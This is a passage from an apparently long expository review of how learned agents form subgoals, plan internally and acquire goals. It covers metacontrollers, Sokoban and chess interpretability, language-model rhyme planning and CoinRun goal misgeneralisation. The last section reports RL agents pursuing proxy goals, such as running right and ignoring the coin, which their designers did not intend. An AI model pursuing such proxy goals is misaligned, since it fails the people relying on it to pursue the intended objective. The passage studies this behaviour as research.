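The base model learned to predict each expert's next action and next observation without ever receiving a reward or a description of the task. The researchers then used a simple linear classifier to try to read the expert's current subgoal from the base model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. In the grid task, accuracy rose from about 30% in early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The classifier also favoured the correct subgoal more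 strongly as the expert moved and its destination became clearer. To predict single steps well, the base model had apparently learned to estimate where the expert was going.

Next, the researchers tried to set the subgoal themselves. They inserted a small change between two layers of the base model:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activations passing between the layers, and U is a table of numbers the researchers trained separately for each subgoal. Switching between these tables in the correct order allowed the base model to complete the longer test sequences with a high success rate, without retraining. This worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements.

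So far, the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels. They replaced the labels with a second network, the metacontroller, which produces U from a code z of only 8 numbers. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, and a gate β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t)z_{t−1}

If β is 0, the old subgoal continues, and if β is 1, the new one takes over, so the gate acts as a learned stopping condition.

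During this training, the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including the future. It needs to, because an expert heading for a red cell may take the same first steps as one heading for a green cell. The researchers keep the base model fixed and train the metacontroller to minimise, at each step,

−ln p(expert's action | observations, codes) + α KL[distribution of z̃ ‖ standard normal distribution]

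The first term rewards codes that help the base model predict the expert. The second penalises codes for containing information about the future. Sending that information once, when the subgoal changes, and then keeping the same code incurs a smaller penalty than repeating it at every step. After training, β was usually close to 0 or 1, and it rose almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed, although no term in the formula directly penalised frequent switching.

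Kobayashi and colleagues call the last stage internal reinforcement learning. A new policy, which has no access to future information, replaces the part of the metacontroller that did. The policy chooses a code, which influences the base model's actions until the gate opens and the policy chooses another. For this policy, the base model is part of the environment.

All the methods in the comparison used a form of policy-gradient learning that compares each attempt's score with the average for its batch. If every attempt in a batch fails, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing. The base model acting alone had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the test sequence, so in nearly every batch, all the attempts failed. If random codes selected the grid's four subgoals equally often and every skill worked, six choices in a row would be right on average once in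 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. After a success, the agent would also have to assign credit among only about six choices, instead of dozens of movements.

| Method | What differed | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The base model explored through single movements | Failed |
| A new code at every step | The gate was always open | Succeeded fairly often at the start, but failed to improve |
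| Joint training | The base model kept changing while the metacontroller learned | Success stayed close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method | It looked for skills in the raw recordings, not in the base model's activations | Success stayed close to zero |

The always-open gate is the most informative comparison. It shows that random codes help exploration even if they last only one step, but that learning from the occasional success required codes that lasted longer. Joint training failed because the two networks usually learned to switch only once, at the start of the recording, so the codes no longer marked the subgoals.

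Some of the evidence for the skills is weaker. The researchers took codes that were active when the robot reached a blue area and inserted them partway through other attempts. This raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. A similar intervention for a transition that the experts had never made raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes influenced the robot but did not reliably control it. The researchers note that the codes were noisy samples taken from different layouts. The metacontroller also needed recordings of nearly optimal behaviour, although the base model could learn from messier ones.

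Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they designed the tasks to have a clear hierarchy. The experts moved from one subgoal to the next, so the boundaries between subgoals were clear. Those boundaries would be much less clear in a recording of someone fetching juice while talking and putting away a chair. Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that predicting behaviour one step at a time can produce internal states that represent longer-term aims, and that training with reward can then build new behaviour from them.

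### Predicting the next subgoal

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen et al., 2026) also learned subgoals from recordings, but used search to reach them. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of world model that predicts compressed codes instead of images. Without a hierarchy, such a model can plan when given a picture of the goal. It tries many random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new sequences near them, and repeats. When the goal is far away, this search takes more computation and becomes inaccurate.

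FF-JEPA adds a second predictor, which takes the current state and predicts where a successful demonstration would be 25 steps later. FF-JEPA then searches for actions that reach that state. The second predictor learns from recordings of successful attempts, which don't have to include the demonstrators' actions. FF-JEPA doesn't need a picture of the final goal either.

The researchers tested it on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The table shows success rates over 256 episodes:

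| Planner | Starts 25 steps from the end of a demonstration | Starts 75 steps from the end | Starts at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model alone, with a picture of the goal | 95% | 4% | 0% |
| FF-JEPA, predicting a single next subgoal | 77% | 89% | 81% |
| FF-JEPA, using a diffusion model to generate subgoals | 96% | 92% | 82% |

With 200 carefully selected demonstrations instead of 8,318, the diffusion version still succeeded from 76% of random positions. In some failures, the predicted subgoal was poor or left the agent out of the scene. In others, the subgoal looked correct but the agent drifted away from it. The results come from a single task, and Masip and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

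The subgoal predictor works like a habit, because it has learned which states lead to which, but not why. The search below it can still find new movements to reach a subgoal. A juice robot with this design could find a new way to move its arm to reach the subgoal of an open cupboard door, but it would keep pursuing that subgoal after the juice turned bitter. To make it fetch something else, someone would have to train the predictor on different demonstrations.

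### Drescher's schemas

Gary Drescher, a student of Marvin Minsky at MIT, had tried much earlier to have an agent derive both its model and its goals from its own experience. His book *Made-Up Minds* (1991) describes a program, based on Piaget's theory of infancy, that controls a simulated baby with a hand and an eye in a small grid world. The program's basic unit, the schema, consists of a context, an action and the result that the action tends to produce in that context. Unlike a rule, a schema predicts what an action would do without recommending it.

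The program starts with a blank schema for each action and looks for results that are more common after the action than at other times. Suppose the hand touches something after 2% of leftward movements and at only 0.1% of other times. A 2% rate is too low for a useful prediction, but it is 20 times the rate at other times, so the program creates a schema with "touch" as its result. It then looks for contexts in which the schema works more often. If a leftward movement leads to touch 95% of the time when an object is visible on the hand's left, the program creates a more specific schema with that context. This two-stage search finds results that are rare overall but reliable under certain conditions.

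Schemas form a chain when the result of one provides the context for the next. For example, "hand at the door, pull, door open" can lead to "door open, reach, pouch in hand." The program can work backwards along such chains from a goal. It can also define a new action that brings about a given result by following whichever chain leads there from the present situation. Such an action is very close to an option with a subgoal, and it is how the program comes to use one action as a means to another, as infants do when they pull a cloth to get a toy.

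The program can also invent new variables. Suppose that reaching to a certain place usually touches nothing, but after one reach touches something, further reaches there do too for a while. The program then creates a new variable, which Drescher called a synthetic item, to represent whatever hidden condition makes the schema work. In this case, the variable roughly means that an object is at that place, whether or not the baby is looking. The program went through several of the early steps in Piaget's account of how infants discover that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

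Drescher's program also allowed goals to change. A state that had often helped the program get something valuable could gain a lasting value of its own, much like a proxy goal. The program might then seek that state, such as an open cupboard, even when it had no immediate use. The main practical weakness was the amount of data the program had to keep. Each schema keeps statistics on every variable, so 1,000 schemas and 500 variables require 500,000 sets of counts. Drescher also gave the program ready-made categories such as "touch", which a robot with a camera would have to learn.

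Erden and Faltings's *Agential AI for Integrated Continual Learning, Deliberative Behavior, and Comprehensible Models* (2025) describes a more recent system that uses similar units. The system learns the conditions for events and plans backwards through them from a goal. When a door opens unexpectedly, it first records everything present as a necessary condition. If a chair was there the first time but the door later opens without it, the system drops the chair from the condition. A separate component divides plans into smaller parts with their own subgoals, but the researchers had not yet connected it to the agent's behaviour. They tested the system only in a simple environment with ready-made yes-or-no variables.

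### Goals as an input, and failures as lessons

Most neural-network agents that pursue many goals use a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which receives a goal g along with the current state s. Director's worker is one example. Changing g immediately switches the same network between fetching the pouch, moving it to the table and putting it in a cupboard, without new rewards.

Training such a policy from rare successes would be slow. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at a different goal. If the robot tries to put the pouch in the left-hand cupboard but drops it on a chair, the attempt still shows how to get a pouch onto the chair. The method stores the attempt a second time with "pouch on the chair" as the goal and gives it a reward for success.

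A simple example is a row of switches that an agent had to set to a target pattern, flipping one at a time. The agent got no sign of progress until the whole pattern was right. A standard learning agent managed up to 13 switches. With relabelling, the same method handled 50, which have about a million billion possible patterns.

Relabelling can mislead an agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a machine gives juice or water at random when a robot presses its button. If the robot relabels every attempt as though its goal had been the drink it received, every press counts as a success, and the robot can wrongly learn that it gets juice whenever it wants juice. Training partly on records that keep the original goals can correct this, because those records include the failures.

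*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) extends a method that learns from the states an agent reaches. If a goal is on the other side of a wall, the direction given by its coordinates leads straight into the wall. The policy instead receives the goal's direction and distance in a learned space, where nearby points tend to be easy to travel between. During practice, the agent also aims for waypoints that it chooses from states it has already visited.

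After training, their agent succeeded more often than the original method on seven of nine navigation and manipulation tasks. Its success rate at pushing a cylinder to a nearby target with a robot arm rose from 4% to 55%. The waypoints helped most when the agent seldom reached the final goal early on. All 45 training runs with waypoints reached the goal, compared with only 38 without them. But the waypoints lowered the agent's success rate at moving a ball to a target from 23% to 13%. Practising directly on the final goal removed most of that loss.

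### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent with many possible goals has to decide which to practise. It learns nothing new from easy goals and wastes time on impossible ones, so researchers including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer have suggested choosing goals on which the agent is improving. An agent that instead chose whatever was unpredictable might watch television static indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable.

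A simple measure of learning progress compares the agent's present chance C of reaching a goal with its chance N episodes earlier:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The absolute value means that goals the agent is forgetting also get attention. Suppose the juice robot has five possible goals and chooses them in proportion to progress:

| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Progress | Share of practice |
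|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the pouch | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| Open the cupboard | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Fetch the pouch from the cupboard | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Close the drawer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Put the pouch on the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the robot always used these shares, it would never discover that a goal at 0% had become possible. A common solution is to make some choices at random. With 20% random choices, opening the cupboard gets 0.8 × 60% + 4% = 52% of practice, and each goal with no progress gets 4%. Once the robot can open the cupboard reliably, progress on that goal falls to zero and fetching the pouch probably becomes the best thing to practise, so a sensible order of lessons can emerge without anyone writing one.

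An agent with thousands of goals can't keep testing itself on all of them. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict its own chance of success from a description of the goal and the scene. The system also keeps older versions of this predictor and estimates progress from the difference between old and new predictions. Because the model represents similar descriptions in similar ways, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for related ones.

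An agent that chooses its own goals was tested in Little-Zoo, a text game in which it can pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. The agent had 25,000 goals, but 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something they required. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals uniformly at random during the 500,000 training episodes would spend about 400,000 on impossible goals and 500 on growing carnivores.

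Over eight training runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach an average success rate of at least 90% in every category. A method that tracked progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore category. MAGELLAN also predicted success on goals it had never practised, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the separate estimates. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, so the agent could dismiss them together. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such a small model and controlled environment to the real world.

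### Whether the goals are new

The agents in MAGELLAN and in Swaminathan and colleagues' work both choose goals from a space that their designers defined. MAGELLAN's agent chooses the order in which it practises its goals, but its designers supplied the full list and a check for when each goal has been reached. Swaminathan and colleagues' agent picks waypoints from its own past. Its designers decided that a goal would be a position of the robot or an object, so the agent could never aim to make the room quieter, for example.

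Director has more freedom, because it learns its own code for possible goals and measures success by comparing states. Some combinations of the code's symbols may describe states it has never visited. But it learns the code from past states, so goals further from those states are less likely to make sense. The skills that Kobayashi and colleagues found came from the experts' goals, and only the order in which the agent combined them was new.

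Agents can also use language to go beyond past experience. In 2020 Cédric Colas and colleagues built an agent that came up with new goals by recombining parts of sentences it had learned. If it knew "grasp the red cat" and "grow the blue plant", it could set itself the goal of growing a red plant. It also learned to judge from the sentence whether it had succeeded, which it needed to do because an agent can't practise a goal without being able to tell when it has reached it. All the words still came from a simulated partner. Drescher's synthetic items arguably go further, because the program can aim for a condition that had no name or variable when it started.

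An agent's goal can be called new if the agent can represent and recognise an outcome that its starting vocabulary could not express. By this standard, Drescher's program could form new goals in a very small world, whereas MAGELLAN's agent only chose among existing ones. This standard is more useful than asking whether the goals combine ingredients the designers provided. All of these goals do, and babies also begin with inherited senses, movements and likings.

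An agent can also form a goal without continuing to pursue it. If it selects goals by learning progress, it drops each goal once it can reach that goal reliably, apart from occasional random practice. If the juice robot worked this way, it would practise fetching juice until it succeeded every time and then move on to something else, whereas a thirsty baby would keep fetching it.

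## What has been found inside trained agents

To find out whether trained networks plan with the information they have, researchers have examined their activations while the networks played games, foraged for food or wrote verse.

### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a classifier like the one Kobayashi and colleagues used to read subgoals from activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether the juice robot's network estimates which cupboard contains the pouch. They record its activations in thousands of situations, note where the pouch was each time, and fit one list of weights for each cupboard. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results for each cupboard, and guesses the cupboard with the highest total. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't compute much itself, and they compare it with a probe that gets only the camera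 image. If the first probe does much better in new situations, the network has probably computed the pouch's location.

However, the network may not use what the probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's outputs far ahead, although the task needs no planning.

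In an intervention, researchers change some activations and watch what the network does. They can add the probe's weights for the right-hand cupboard, set some activations to zero, or copy in activations from another situation (activation patching). If the robot then opens the right-hand cupboard, the activations must have affected its choice. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because changing a signal the network doesn't use would make no difference. But a big enough change can disrupt any network, so a good experiment also tests random changes of a similar size.

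### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, and it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design.

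The network's activations have the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. The researchers call one round of updates a tick. They trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction.

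Each probe took 32 numbers as input and had five possible outputs (up, down, left, right and never), so it needed only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its prediction about a square in that square's activations.

When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from the agent to the boxes and from the boxes to the targets. In some levels, the network began with a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. The network extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. It also revised its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, as an agent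 would have to in the route test. The researchers judged these cases by eye, which makes the cases weaker evidence than the measurements.

In 1,000 levels, the researchers made the agent stand still for 5 steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. The board didn't change, but the probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate as the ticks went by, so the network was evidently improving its plan.

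For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each kind:

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
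|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes had very uneven effects, and some worked often. The "never" signals may also have simply made the agent avoid certain squares. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the intervention produced a new plan along the whole long route, including squares the researchers had not changed.

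They also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured the probes' accuracy and how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved when it had 5 extra steps to think. The two were strongly correlated, so the network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when it began to represent plans clearly. Many things improve together during training, so the correlation would be weak evidence without the interventions.

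This network had some advantages, since its activations match the board square by square and its repeated ticks suit a step-by-step search. The researchers also found signs of planning in a network without repeated ticks and in a simplified Pac-Man game. However, they consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Local rules that add up to a search

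*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network makes its plans. The researchers no longer needed probes, because they could read the plan directly from the activations. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represented paths: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 for combinations of directions. Some represented roughly the next 10 moves and others the moves after that, so the network could plan to push one box right from a square and, much later, push another box down from the same square.

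The network extends these paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Each kernel therefore works like a local rule, such as "if 'push right' is active here, activate it one square further right".

A simplified example shows how the rules combine. Five squares lie in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The network detects both and activates "push right" on the box's square and on square 4, from which a push would put the box on the target. A forward kernel then extends the path from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel extends the other path from square 4 to square 3, joining the two into a complete route. Other kernels can turn a path round a corner, but they have smaller weights, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

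Meanwhile, a second path has started downwards from the box and run into a wall. The network gives squares at walls a negative value in the path channels. The kernels that extend paths also carry this negative value back along the second path, one square at a time, erasing the path.

Sometimes two paths remain, and the channels for different directions then suppress each other. Suppose "push right" has a value of 0.6 on the box's square and "push down" has 0.5, and in each round both lose half of the other's value. After one round they are at 0.35 and 0.20, and after two rounds at 0.25 and 0.025, so the direction that started slightly ahead is chosen. These numbers are invented, and the real channels also strengthen themselves. Other channels compute the agent's route to the correct side of the box and then select its next move.

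Taufeeque and colleagues followed one case in a 20-by-20-square level. A path growing back from the target went down the wrong branch at a junction and ended at a wall. Negative values spread back along the path and weakened that branch, and the path then grew along the other branch until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall. In similar cases from 512 levels, forcing the values in the long-term channels stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring square of the path 85% of the time. In the short-term channels, which also use negative values for other purposes, it did so 49% of the time.

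TD learning also passes information backwards from the end of a route, but over many episodes and by changing what the agent has learned. This network does it within a few ticks by changing only its activations, so it can use the information in a level it has never seen.

To test whether the agent depended on the path channels, the researchers erased the channels' memory at every step and let the network recompute them from the current picture of the board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there were more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased the memory of just 37 path channels, chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

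Changing the path channels also controlled the agent more reliably than probes did. Changing the box channels produced the intended move in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for earlier probes, and changing the agent channels produced it in 53%, compared with 21%. The earlier probes had given weight to some channels that only correlated with the plan.

The researchers then used their explanation to fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that extend and maintain the paths by 1.2, the paths reached further and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the paths stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The success of this one adjustment is good evidence for the explanation.

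In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead, the network chose the shorter one. The agent normally takes short routes because they are usually completed first and then suppress the alternatives, and it doesn't seem to compare the routes' lengths.

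The competition between directions appeared suddenly in training. For the first 10 million steps, the relevant weights were close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction strengthened itself and suppressed the others, and afterwards these weights mostly grew. The researchers found the same main parts in four more networks that started from different random weights. They can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route.

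### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a network with an explicit search, but the researchers used only the network, which suggests a move in a single pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, so that the puzzles were less likely to be solvable just by recognising a familiar pattern.

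Like the Sokoban network, Leela keeps separate activations for each square. The researchers made a small change to a position that affected which move was best, such as adding a pawn. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the activations of the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply lowered the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no obvious role was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

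They also found a component that often carried information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate move. Blocking that connection did more damage than blocking the component's 4,095 other connections together. A probe could identify the player's future move 92% of the time. Cruz (2025) later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

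A network can find a good move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. These puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead, since a probe could identify the player's future move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in the puzzles that Leela solved.

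Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers gave more weight to safety and less to attack. When the researchers changed the activations to reduce this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 it had solved before.

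Training had not rewarded the mistake directly. Leela learns to copy the results of its own search, and when the researchers ran that search on the failed puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. Playing safe is probably a good rule in most games, but the network also applied it to puzzles where it was wrong. Infants similarly look longer at a toy that turns up in the wrong place but still reach for the old hiding place.

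### A foraging agent with a memory

Unlike the pieces on a game board, a pouch in a cupboard is out of sight. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. Each agent could see only the 9 by 11 squares around it, and to survive it had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agents had a network with memory but no separate world model.

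In a new arena, an agent first explored in widening loops, then began returning directly to places where it had found food. It tended to choose places it had visited more recently, where it had eaten less and met fewer predators. A simple probe could use the memory network's activations to estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

The researchers describe this as implicit planning, but it is much weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments. They had trained the agents to predict their own position as well as to earn reward. Without this extra training, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The researchers also only read the agents' activations and didn't change them. If an agent always walks in similar loops, a probe can predict its future position whether or not the agent has compared any routes. The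 experiment does show that an agent can use memory to return to food it can't see, but a rule that scores remembered places by their food and danger would be enough for that.

### Planning ahead in language models

Language models write one token, usually a word or part of a word, at a time. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", a model could write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Anthropic had expected its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to write most of the line first.

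*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that a language model could plan the last word of a line before writing the line. The model represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote a line about hunger that ended in that word. When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

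Hanna and Ameisen used these two effects to define a plan. A representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to select the noun before it writes "an".

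The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. When the researchers removed the features for words like "accountant", the models became worse at choosing "an". When they made those features five times stronger, models that had wrongly written "a" often switched to "an". Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct. The models write "a" most of the time anyway, so planning to use a particular noun matters mainly when that noun needs "an".

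The same models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. They often identified a rhyme early, and the larger ones found a correct rhyme more than half the time, but they did not choose the earlier words to prepare for it. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports both identifying a rhyme early and choosing earlier words to prepare for it in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in larger models, information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line, but being able to read it there doesn't prove that the models use it.

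*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in smaller open models. This failed in all 8,640 lines, although the same kind of intervention could change the rhyme at the moment the model wrote it. The paper reports finding no plan but does not rule one out, because larger models may plan more or the method may have missed a plan in another form. Current evidence best supports the view that some language models plan a few words ahead in some tasks and that this is more common in larger models, so a failure to find planning in small models is weak evidence about the largest ones.

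### Networks that rely on narrow rules

Some networks solve problems with less tidy procedures than the Sokoban search. In 2025 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. For 47 + 38, one rule might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both, so the model can get the right answer without adding the units and tens and carrying the 1.

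A network can also have a good model and use it only some of the time. The standard example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found the state of the board in its activations and could change its predictions by editing it there. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that careful studies also found various brittle rules in the same network, so its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

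Tests of behaviour can lead researchers to underestimate an agent's world model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of turns from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave good directions, but did much worse when forced to take detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained many impossible streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looked inside such a network and found an accurate map of the intersections and the streets between them. Interventions showed that the network used this map to navigate. The paper argues that a network also has to track where it is and apply the map to its next move, and may use several strategies to do so. An agent with an accurate map could therefore still navigate badly.

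The clearest example of rules that use a world model comes from Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain each digit once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a network trained on step-by-step solutions. Its activations represented rows, columns and boxes as units. Some components each covered one of these units, or a group of three, and applied a simple rule that made the digits already there less likely and the missing ones more likely. If a cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column 4, 5 and 6, and its box 7 and 8, three such rules together leave only 9, with no need to search ahead.

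### Whether rules and planning are rivals

In the Sokoban network, rules and planning describe the same process at two levels. Each kernel applies a simple rule to nearby squares. Together, the kernels construct possible routes for a new level, discard blocked ones and select one before the agent moves. This is planning even though each rule is simple, just as a conventional chess program searches even though each of its instructions is simple. The network's evaluation of routes is crude, however.

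The two descriptions conflict when they predict different behaviour. Extra ticks improved the Sokoban network's predictions in new levels, and marking one route as "never" produced a complete plan for another. Neither should have happened if the network had only stored a response to each familiar arrangement of boxes. The Sudoku rules can fill in a forced cell without comparing future sequences, so there is no reason to call that step planning. Leela has both kinds of process, and they compete. Its look-ahead finds the sacrifice, but a general preference for safety sometimes overrides it.

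The Sokoban result also bears on how planning might develop. Ruthenis expected training to produce a general-purpose search that the rules could then use, while Turner thought that search would grow out of the rules' own planning machinery. Taufeeque and colleagues' finding is closer to Turner's picture, since the network's search consists of the rules that extend, erase and choose paths. But this search only finds routes for boxes and for the agent, so the result can't show how an agent would develop a general-purpose search.

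Like the juice robot that searched for a route to bitter juice, the Sokoban agent may not be goal-directed in the psychologists' full sense. It can respond to a new wall at once, but it starts a path at every target it detects, and no known part of its mechanism tracks a target's current value. If putting boxes on targets stopped earning reward, the agent would probably keep planning routes to the targets until further training changed its weights.

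## How goals form and change over training

The Sokoban agent's activations don't show why training made it pursue targets rather than something else that correlated with reward. Researchers study this by controlling what an agent experiences in training and then giving it choices that its training didn't settle.

### The coin and the wall

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained actor-critic agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring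 the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues something its designers didn't intend. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting coins. But in training, running to the right earned the same reward as seeking coins and was apparently easier to learn.

When just 2% of training levels had a coin in a random place, the agents missed coins much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. A maze task needed more variety, as agents trained with cheese in or near the top right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent generalised correctly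 even though every coin in its rewarded training was on the right, but that agent kept learning in the changed levels, without reward information.

A proxy can also be a step toward the reward. In another maze, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Drescher's program could similarly give lasting value to a state that had often been useful.

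The CoinRun agent may not have had a goal. Langosco and colleagues let it run through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But the actor ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have stopped or turned back. This one seems to have learned a rule to go right and enough skill to follow it past new obstacles.

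The researchers' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation would still count many such agents as goal-directed. It compares how probable an agent's path is under two explanations: that the agent pursues some reward, or that it follows some policy without a goal. In a small grid where the researchers had moved the goal, a path to the old location was about eight million times more probable under the first explanation. But the result depends on which rewards and policies one considers likely beforehand, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. It also doesn't show whether the agent compares possible routes.

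### Putting an agent's preferences on one scale

CoinRun tests one intended goal against one proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences in many new situations from everything it had trained on.

Each of Brown and Young's agents saw a picture of an 8 by 8 maze containing one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended when it reached the object or after 200 steps. Objects were black, red or blue crosses, diamonds, plusses or rings, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents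 with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

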